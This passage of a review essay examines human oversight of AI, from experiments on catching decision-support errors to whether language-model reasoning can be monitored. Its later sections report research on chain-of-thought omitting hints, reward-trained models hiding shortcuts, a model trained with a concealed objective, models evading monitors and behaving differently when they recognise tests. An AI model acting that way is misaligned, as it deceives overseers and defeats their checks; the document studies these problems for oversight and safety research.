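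The error rates are a more serious problem. The AI was wrong half of the time in the exam experiment, 35% of the time on the logic questions and 16% of the time on the reviews, whereas a hospital tool might be wrong on 5% of films. People who rarely meet an error probably look for one less carefully, so these experiments may overstate how many errors an overseer would catch in practice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Agreeing with the AI more was therefore always an improvement, and the study could not show whether explanations help anyone catch an error.

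Researchers use so many errors because they need about 90 wrong outputs with explanations and 90 without to reliably detect a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of errors people catch. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, they would need about 1,800 cases in each condition.

Some experiments, including Bansal's and Marusich's, also told people after each decision whether they had been right. That lets people learn where the AI fails, which makes the task easier than overseeing a hiring or lending system, where the overseer may never find out. All the experiments discussed here showed one person a series of individual cases. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are and what the overseer can do about them, as well as on the overseer's ability. An overseer who can ask a colleague, order another scan or report a pattern to the safety team might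 make better use of an explanation than someone who can only click "agree" or "disagree".

A large hospital could close much of this gap by testing explanations on its own staff. If ten radiologists each read 180 old films with heat maps and another 180 without, they would supply the 1,800 readings per condition. Both sets would include the tool's errors at their real rate. The hospital would need to count the errors radiologists missed separately from the correct outputs they overruled.

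## Whether knowing the limits helps people catch errors

If the limits view is right, overseers who know where a system fails should catch more of its errors than overseers who don't. Researchers have tested this by giving people confidence scores, descriptions of a model's weak spots, or practice on its failures. This often helped people choose better when to rely on the system. It helped them correct the system's errors much less reliably, and it worked best on cases they could have handled well without the system.

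### Confidence scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compares the two kinds of information most directly. Its 72 participants saw eight facts about a person from US census data, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw some information from a model and chose between their own prediction and the model's. They did this for 40 cases, after 20 practice cases. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

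People who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them switched about equally often regardless of the model's confidence. The scores had the same effect when participants could not see the prediction and had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model.

The participants' final decisions were no more accurate, though. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of confidence. When a low score gave participants reason to doubt the model, their own answers were usually even less likely to be right. The same could happen in a hospital that refers films to a radiologist when its AI tool is uncertain. Accuracy improves only if the radiologist reads those films better than the tool does.

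In a second experiment, nine more people saw a chart of SHAP values instead of a confidence score. They switched less often than people who saw scores, and their switching did not follow the model's confidence. Accuracy again did not differ significantly. These results favour confidence scores as a guide to when to rely on a model, but each condition had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

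People also have trouble using an AI's accuracy figure when they don't know their own accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants were right less than half the time on their own and knew that the AI did much better. Still, each extra point of confidence in their own answer cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. They weighed the AI against how sure they felt, which is weak evidence that an answer is right when the person is usually wrong.

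### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction shows a model's uncertainty through the length of a list of possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming an object seen for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. One group had no help, one saw the model's top three answers, and one saw a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the right answer equally often.

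People made more accurate decisions with conformal lists than with fixed lists or no help on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. This is some of the best evidence that an accurate signal of uncertainty helps people decide. But the model's top answer alone was right 67.2% of the time on that task, and on two of the three tasks it was more accurate than people with any kind of help. No group saw just the top answer with a confidence score, so the trial can't show that a list works better than an ordinary recommendation.

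The benefit may also shrink when there are few possible answers. Cutting 20 possible objects to two saves a person a lot of searching, but a radiologist who sees the list "disease, no disease" learns only that the tool is unsure. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a list does not show which of its answers is more credible. When the model was poor at recognising certain objects, such as bandages and batteries, its lists tended to make people worse at recognising them.

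### Which failures people can learn

An overseer might work out a system's weaknesses from experience. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested which weaknesses people can learn. They built a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on a factory line were defective. Players who accepted Marvin's verdict won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that supplied the correct answer but paid nothing. Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule, such as one that made it fail on small circles, and players could make money only by learning the rule.

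People learned simple, consistent rules, but slowly. One player first decided that Marvin failed on small red circles. She then lost money on blue ones, and she made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds. Scores fell when the rule had two parts or the objects had more features.

Players had much more trouble when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. They barely improved, and only about half chose the better option. The exceptions made the pattern harder to see but did not change the best strategy, because accepting an object outside the rule still earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) and accepting one inside it lost an average of 13 cents.

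Real tools usually fail in this untidy way. Even on portable films, the X-ray tool was right about most of the patients it cleared. A radiologist might read hundreds of films before noticing that the tool did worse on portable ones, and unlike the players, she would seldom learn right away that it had been wrong. So she has to learn about this weakness from pooled records.

Updates to the system can also make what she has learned out of date. The 2019 paper advises developers to avoid updates that introduce errors on cases where people have learned to trust the system. It cites an earlier finding that a person and a system can perform worse together after an update that makes the system more accurate.

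### Telling people where a model is weak

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people about an AI's weaknesses as they judged the cases affected. The 225 participants were asked to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds, with 30 cases each. Some had no help, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some saw those answers plus a note whenever a case belonged to one of two groups on which the AI was weak. For the hotel reviews, the note gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case, which was 40% in one group and 20% in the other.

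| Task | Groups on which the AI was weak | Did the notes raise accuracy on them, compared with the AI's answers alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words | No significant difference |
| | More than three exclamation marks | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | No significant difference |
| | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two species of wren | No significant difference |
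| | Two species of woodpecker | Yes |

On the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI and the notes did significantly better overall than people with no help. The paper counts this as support for the notes, but the fairer comparison is with people who saw the AI's answers without notes. The overall difference between those two groups was not significant on any task.

On the woodpeckers, people with no AI also did better than people who saw its answers without a warning. The notes therefore seem to have undone harm caused by the AI's advice, and withholding the advice might have worked as well.

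The results for reviews are more puzzling, because a review is either genuine or fake. If the AI is right 20% of the time, anyone who always chooses the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's answer on all ten reviews with notes would have got seven right. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. An instruction such as "choose the opposite" might have helped them more than a percentage.

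### Training on failures

Training gives people practice in using what they know. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested such training with 150 people who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group first worked through nine chosen examples, saw after each whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI.

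Only 25 of the 50 people in this group wrote correct rules. Their answers matched the correct ones more closely than the other 25 people's did (a score of 62.8 against 53.5), but this may be because careful people are better at both writing rules and answering questions. The whole group scored 58.2. An untrained group scored 57.6, but it had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Even people who wrote correct rules often failed to follow them.

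*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) improved on this method. Software searched for types of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each type. Trainees tried an example of each, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description with advice to use or ignore the AI. Afterward they repeated the examples they got wrong. The experiment's two tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred road photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

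| Condition | Traffic lights, % right | Exam questions, % right |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With the AI and advice on when to use it | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| With the AI, after training | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With the AI, after training, and with advice | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Training raised accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.4 points, the only significant improvement over people who used the AI without training. It made no difference on the exam questions, perhaps because the AI's written explanations already showed when it was unsure. Advice on each case did not significantly help on either task.

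Everyone in the experiment, trained or not, first read a card that listed the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image. On the traffic-light task, people who had only read the card did no better with the AI than without it. Some of the card's entries could hardly have helped them. The AI was right on 62% of images with one to four traffic lights and on 86% of images with none, but people could tell which figure applied only by doing the task themselves.

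Providers could make the same mistake in their instructions for use by describing limits that users can't recognize in a particular case. A warning that the tool misses more disease on portable films helps a radiologist because she can see that a film is portable. A warning that it misses small tumours is just as accurate, but when the tool clears a film, she doesn't know whether there is a small tumour on it.

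Practice also seems to reduce automation bias more than a warning does. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training later showed less of this bias. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

### When errors are rare

The systems in these experiments were often wrong, in one case on 8 of 15 test questions, but overseers at work may encounter an error once a day or once a month. According to the EDPS, it is well documented that people who supervise automated systems become less vigilant when failures are rare.

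Some of this decline is rational, and knowing the tool's accuracy can make it worse. The radiologist in the signal detection example had a sensitivity d′ of 1.37. If p is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, the criterion that gives her the most correct decisions is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

If half the outputs are wrong, the reviewer's threshold for flagging, c, is 0 and she flags about 75% of the errors. If 5% are wrong, c rises to about 2.15 and she flags only 7% of the errors. She can tell good outputs from bad equally well in both cases, but if she kept c at 0 when only 5% are wrong, most of her objections would be mistaken, so she seldom objects.

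A missed disease does more harm than a second look at a healthy patient, so the hospital would not want her to simply maximize the number of correct decisions. If it counts a miss as 20 times as bad, the best criterion returns to almost 0, and she should flag about three-quarters of the errors along with about a quarter of the correct outputs. To set her criterion, she needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does as well as how often the tool fails. The hospital also has to give her time for the second looks.

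A wrong suggestion can mislead even a skilled, attentive overseer, as it did the radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment. EDPS concludes from that experiment that hospitals should consider showing the AI's confidence and training radiologists in its strengths and limitations. Both proposals are reasonable, but the finding doesn't show whether they work, because it compares how radiologists performed with right and wrong suggestions, not whether informed radiologists performed better than uninformed ones.

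Because real threats are rare, airport software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. If the hospital's tool is wrong on 5% of outputs and the hospital plants an equal number of errors, the radiologist will see an error in roughly one output in ten. The hospital must remove every planted error before it reaches a patient's record, and the method works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones.

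### Overseers who put the company first

Knowing a system's limits would also do little for an overseer who does not want to act on that knowledge. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, examines this problem in hiring and lending. The JRC team behind the project reports that 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with AI recommendations that were either fair or biased (EU Policy Lab, 2024).

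EDPS reports that the professionals in the study were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. EU Policy Lab writes that they "largely ignored AI advice". That is nearly the opposite of automation bias, but it doesn't protect applicants either. An overseer who ignores every recommendation discards the fair ones along with the discriminatory ones, and leaves applicants exposed to any biases of her own.

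Participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked fitting intentions. Such an overseer could see from a table that the system underrates women, but the table would not give her a reason to correct the error if she thinks her employer prefers the result.

### Built-in safeguards and the EDPS checklist

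The EDPS said in 2025 that it is "not sufficient" for operators to be aware of a system's limitations, and that systems also need safeguards to stop them from operating beyond their intended function. It cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A driver who knew that cameras struggle with glare would still have had very little time to react. The EDPS wants systems to check whether they can do a task reliably and to hand over to a person if they can't. For instance, a benefits system might pass a claim to an official when the claimant's income records conflict with their declared income.

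Such a safeguard suits the conflicting records because software can compare two numbers. The truck is a much harder case because a system that doesn't detect it has no obvious trigger for handing over control. The safeguard would have to rely on something the system can measure, such as the glare. Built-in safeguards therefore work best for limits that somebody has already identified, and they reduce the overseer's need to remember those limits.

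In 2026 EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turned this position into questions that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. It is not a test of legal compliance. It covers what overseers know, how they work and how the organisation checks on them:

- mandatory training on the system's capabilities and limits, with exercises based on known failures
- confidence scores, and a plain-language account of the system's logic or its reasons for each decision
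- a maximum workload per shift, and no other tasks during oversight
- authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- regular planted errors, where these would not harm anyone or disrupt the operators' work
- periodic tests of how well people decide without the system
- a fresh look at the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete

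To use an accuracy figure for the AI, overseers need to know their own accuracy, which they could learn by being tested without the system. The checklist's suggested measures of success, error detection rate and override frequency, are weaker because neither measures how many correct outputs an overseer rejects.

According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use. This is sensible, but it means that the systems an institution approves will seldom fail, and people find it hardest to stay alert when failures are rare. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. In a passage that EDPS quotes, she called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a machine that was given the job because it does it better.

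### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks the problem lies in the laws themselves. His argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence does not show that people can do what these policies expect of them.
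3. The condition therefore offers little protection, but it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt.
4. When the system does harm, the overseer is there to take the blame.

He would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

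The second step is strong as a claim about evidence, but weaker if it means that oversight never works. In the traffic-light experiment, for example, training made people's final decisions more accurate. The third step doesn't depend on oversight always failing. If a law accepts a person's presence as a safeguard regardless of how many errors that person catches, it will approve both effective and ineffective oversight. This objection applies less to the AI Act than to a law that only forbids fully automated decisions, because the Act requires effective oversight and regulates accuracy separately. But it sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch.

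Green's alternative is harder to apply outside government, because the public does not vote on a bank's credit model. EDPS describes a related proposal by Laux that could be adapted more easily. Laux distrusts overseers' abilities and motives, so organisations would have to justify each system in a detailed report, rotate the people who supervise it, and publish tests of how well the oversight works. Both proposals require more knowledge of a system's limits than current practice does, but from institutions rather than individual overseers.

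### Are badly designed jobs to blame?

Defenders of the limits view can reply that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs. The Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged changes would have failed whatever they knew about the algorithm, and so would the Robodebt staff whose targets rewarded speed. People did better when their working conditions were better, such as when they practised with feedback. If so, a well-informed overseer with enough time, real authority and some planted errors to keep her alert would do much better than the experiments suggest.

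This accounts well for the Polish advisers and the JRC study, but less well for the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Its participants had no manager to please and saw an accurate warning on the case it concerned, yet they corrected significantly more errors in only one of six groups. On some cases they probably couldn't have done much better than the AI, and a better job description wouldn't have changed that. Defenders of explanations can likewise reply that a hospital might have shown its heat maps to the wrong people at the wrong time. Both sides need to name a design in advance and predict how many errors it will catch.

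The reply is more persuasive if it means that the hospital, rather than the radiologist, should act on the knowledge. A hospital that knows its tool misses 40% of disease on portable films can hide the tool's verdict on those films and have the radiologist read them without it, so she doesn't have to remember a warning. The woodpecker result suggests that this could work as well as warning her. It wouldn't help with weaknesses that nobody has found yet. The radiologist's main protection against those is to read each film before she sees the verdict.

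## Whether the reasoning of language models can be read

A hospital can work around a weakness in its X-ray tool once the weakness is known, because the tool does one job on one kind of image. Developers now build many systems on language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can attempt almost any task that people can describe. Some of these systems are agents, which work through a task using tools such as email, a calendar or a database.

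*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recruitment agent. It compares CVs with the job requirements, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. Its overseer might be a recruiter who must approve its actions.

Nobody could give this recruiter a complete list of the agent's limits. Suppose applicants send CVs in 5 file formats and 20 languages for 50 kinds of job, and the agent can combine its tools in 10 ways. That makes 50,000 groups of cases, and testing each on 20 applications would take a million runs. The list would still omit whatever the testers had not thought of, such as a sentence in a CV that the model mistakes for an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this open-endedness among the features that distinguish agents, along with the way errors build up over many steps.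 If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the agent will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time.

The employer can shorten the list by restricting the agent to one language and one family of jobs, and even a partial list is useful. But the limits view is clearly weaker here than it was for X-rays. The view that overseers need reasons seems stronger, at least at first, because a language model produces sentences that look like reasons.

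### Where the reasons come from

The recruiter can ask the agent why it ranked an applicant 43rd, but the model generates its explanation after the ranking, and that explanation need not match what produced the ranking. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) documents such a mismatch in how one of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you carry the one, although it had not added the numbers that way.

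Anthropic has also reported evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. If so, some explanations a model gives on request may draw on what happened inside it, but the recruiter cannot tell which ones.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. There is more reason to think it is faithful, because each new word depends on the text so far, so the model can use the chain as working memory, like figures on scrap paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an opportunity to check models for an intention to misbehave, but calls the method imperfect and warns that it might be fragile.

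The remaining source is the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the computations inside a neural network without relying on anything the model writes. The researchers used it to discover what the model was doing with 36 and 59. It requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

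*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought. The model must need the chain for complex reasoning, the chain must be in readable language, and it must match what the model computed. A monitor reading the chain must also catch harmful behaviour, and must do so better than one that sees only the model's actions.

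In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought reflects how it reached its answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or an answer key hidden in the question's data. If the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

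Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the researchers corrected for this. Suppose there are four options, and in 100 questions the model switches to the hinted answer 30 times and to the other two new answers 6 times in total. Random switching sends about 3 answers to each of those two, so it probably accounts for about 3 of the 30 as well. That leaves 27 switches due to the hint. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 9 cases, the disclosure rate is 9 out of 27, or 33%.

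When the models used a hint, their chains of thought mentioned it on average 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for R1. Both rates were lower on harder questions. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of shortcuts, the researchers trained a model on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six versions of the experiment its chain of thought mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The chain of thought often contained a justification for the wrong answer instead.

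The recruiter might therefore read a chain of thought that attributes a candidate's high ranking to her project experience, when she actually moved up because of a note in the file that the manager liked her. With a disclosure rate of 25%, the recruiter would miss the note's influence in three cases out of four. If disclosures were independent, someone who read ten such transcripts would have a 94% chance of seeing the influence disclosed at least once. At a disclosure rate of 2%, that chance would fall to 18%. If the model never wrote about an influence, no number of transcripts would reveal it.

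Syed and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments of this type that omitting an influence makes a written rationale an unreliable audit record, though it does not establish that the model intends to deceive. Hints are also a demanding test of chains of thought, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. A model should write down more of its reasoning when it cannot do the task without written steps.

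### Less of the reasoning is on the page

That defence has weakened during 2026, because models can now do much harder tasks without written steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without showing any working. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes.

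Choosing between two CVs probably requires less unwritten reasoning than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a recruitment agent may well not need its written reasons to reach a decision. Written reasons of that kind were the least reliable in the hint experiments.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions and did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models avoided detection by monitors more often than earlier ones.

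Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that the leading models had little control over their chains of thought.

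By November the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes chains of thought harder to monitor. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes of architecture also improve this ability. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models produced, can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, which would make the problem a result of progress in general rather than of one product's design.

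These measurements are indirect, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a model that can reason silently or leave something out of its written reasoning may not do so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) directly compares 12 models' control over their reasoning with how well a monitor can predict their answers. The monitor reads the chain of thought without the final answer and predicts something about that answer, such as whether a planted hint influenced it or whether the model will claim to have finished a task for which it lacked information. How closely control tracked the monitor's success depended on the kind of control and the kind of prediction. A rise in control is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much a monitor will miss.

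Predicting such things is also an easier goal than complete faithfulness. A chain of thought can leave out much of what the model computed and still show a recruiter what they need to know, for example that the model couldn't open an applicant's certificate and is about to rank her anyway.

Developers report the decline themselves, though unevenly. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, and Google DeepMind's that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible. Because OpenAI released Astra despite this decrease, Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. They also found that no leading developer discloses all five indicators they recommend, though each has appeared in at least one developer's reports.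 In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that accountability should not be sacrificed for greater capability.

Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had deliberately been made less monitorable. In other models, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But a chain of thought can be informative about the output without being faithful. For example, a chain that argued for a candidate's project experience and then ranked her first would predict the ranking even if the manager's note had decided it.

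### Looking inside the model

If the text a model writes is unreliable, researchers can try to examine the network's internal state directly. At every step, this state is a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that appear when the model is processing a particular concept, such as Texas or an apology. They then look for circuits, the connections through which some features switch on others.

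In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) confirmed this by replacing the Texas features with those for California, after which the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a heat map or a SHAP value, because changing the supposed cause changed the output as predicted.

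Overseeing a system takes more than tracing one short answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to an audit. They trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal when asked. The objective was to write whatever would get a high score from the program that had scored its answers in training, even when the high score came from a flaw in that program. One invented flaw was that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so the model put chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who knew none of this then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

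| | Three of the teams | The fourth team |
|---|---|---|
| Could query the model | Yes | Yes |
| Could examine its internals | Yes | No |
| Could search its training data | Yes | No |
| Found the hidden objective | All three | No |

The teams that succeeded used several techniques, including tools for reading features, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training documents. Because they had both the model's internals and its training data, the result can't show how much the internals contributed. But it shows how little a buyer might discover, since an employer that uses a commercial model is in the same position as the fourth team, and its recruiter has much less than three days.

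Later work separates the two kinds of access somewhat better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's internal state into ordinary sentences with a pair of language models:

1. The first takes a list of activations and writes a description of it.
2. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
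3. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the internal state.

In an automated test, AI investigators using this tool were better at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than investigators using other tools, and they could succeed without access to the model's training data. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed signs that the model had recognized it was being tested, even though it hadn't written this.

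The researchers point out that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help the second model reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a person, for instance if some phrase had become a code that only the two models use. The team therefore checked its audit findings with independent methods. Such checks are the best answer to Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanation algorithms, which applies to the translator too.

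Such tools can reveal misbehaviour that ordinary testing misses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but that it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. A hospital or employer relying on the original results would have known how the model behaved in tests, but not how it might behave in use.

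This is probably the best argument against relying on testing alone. The X-ray tool could not distinguish a validation film from a patient's, so its error rate in the test was a fair guide to its error rate in use. That is no longer true for a model that can tell the difference and behaves differently.

### How far interpretability can go

Amodei argued that interpretability is needed because developers train a language model instead of designing it, so they cannot predict what it will do from a design, and tests cover only some of the situations it will meet. He thought a reliable way of looking inside a model could reveal a dangerous tendency before it caused harm, much as a scan can reveal a disease before symptoms appear. He wanted interpretability to be able to detect most problems in models by 2027, but thought AI might become extremely powerful before then.

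He also writes that companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. By this argument, reading a system's mechanism is a way to find its limits when it is too open-ended to test exhaustively. Knowing a system's limits and understanding its reasoning would then no longer be alternatives, at least for the people who examine the model.

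In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against relying on mechanistic interpretability. They describe large models as complex systems, in which behaviour arises from a huge number of weak interactions. A full account of a large network may be far too long for anyone to understand, but meteorologists forecast storms without following each molecule of air. The paper also points to poor results after years of effort. Researchers spent months working out how one large model answered multiple-choice questions, and their account held up only partly when they changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study and control the broad patterns in a model's activations than its smallest parts.

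Both sides have an interest in their own position, since Amodei's company has invested heavily in mechanistic interpretability and Hendrycks helped to develop the approach he recommends in its place. They disagree mainly about how useful partial understanding is. The objection about complexity is close to decisive if an account of a model is useful only once it is nearly complete, but it matters much less if a tool can answer one important question about a model that nobody otherwise understands.

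The leading teams have since moved somewhat closer to their critics' position. Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a practical problem and measures whether a method helps to solve it. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully, and now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

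One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' reasoning has become harder to monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining it completely, and Anthropic already runs monitors that use such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

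Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to have been largely right about complete explanations but too pessimistic about looking inside models. The Sonnet 4.5 result came from adjusting one broad pattern in the activations, which is close to what they recommended, and it corrected a wrong answer from behavioural tests. Amodei's target for 2027 still looks far from being met.

### What the recruiter can use

The recruiter has access to hardly any of this. The experiments on internal activity took place inside the companies that make the models, and her employer may not see a complete chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, in May 2026, OpenAI's reasoning models returned summaries instead of the raw text, and some of Anthropic's most capable models omitted the reasoning by default. A recruiter given a summary would be reading a model's account, which can leave out parts of a chain of thought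 that may itself have omitted what mattered.

The law gives her little guidance. The AI Act has no category for agents, and Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Office had published no guidance on them by early 2026. This year's amendment mentions agentic AI, but only as an example in a list of codes that define what certification bodies may assess. Syed and colleagues observe that the Act's rules on oversight are easier to apply to a single decision than to an agent that makes hundreds of linked decisions in one task.

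They suggest that compliance is likely to depend less on presenting a chain of thought than on reconstructing four things: the inputs, the tool calls, the approvals and the outcomes. A tool call is an instruction from the model to other software, such as a search or an email. Software outside the model can record these events as they happen, so the record doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. For the recruitment agent, part of such a log might look like this:

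| Step | What the log records | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read 200 CVs | Each file opened and the text extracted | Three files came out blank, and those applicants ranked last |
| Look up an applicant | The search and the page retrieved | The page is about someone else with the same name |
| Rank the applicants | The scores and the instructions in force | An old job description was still in use |
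| Send 150 rejections | Each email, who approved it and when | The recruiter approved them all in ten minutes |

The recruiter can check the first three without a theory of how the model reasons. The last is about her own reviewing. Four seconds per rejection is too short to count as oversight, and someone at the systemic layer should see that figure.

Syed and colleagues' suggestion is a judgement about legal compliance, though, and doesn't show that overseers with logs catch more errors. A log of several hundred steps could easily overwhelm a recruiter, as the extra numbers seem to have overwhelmed people in the apartment experiments. Software would have to pick out the blank files for her. It might also show her the agent's plan in advance, but Syed and colleagues warn that a plan helps only if it captures what the agent will do when its tools return something unexpected.

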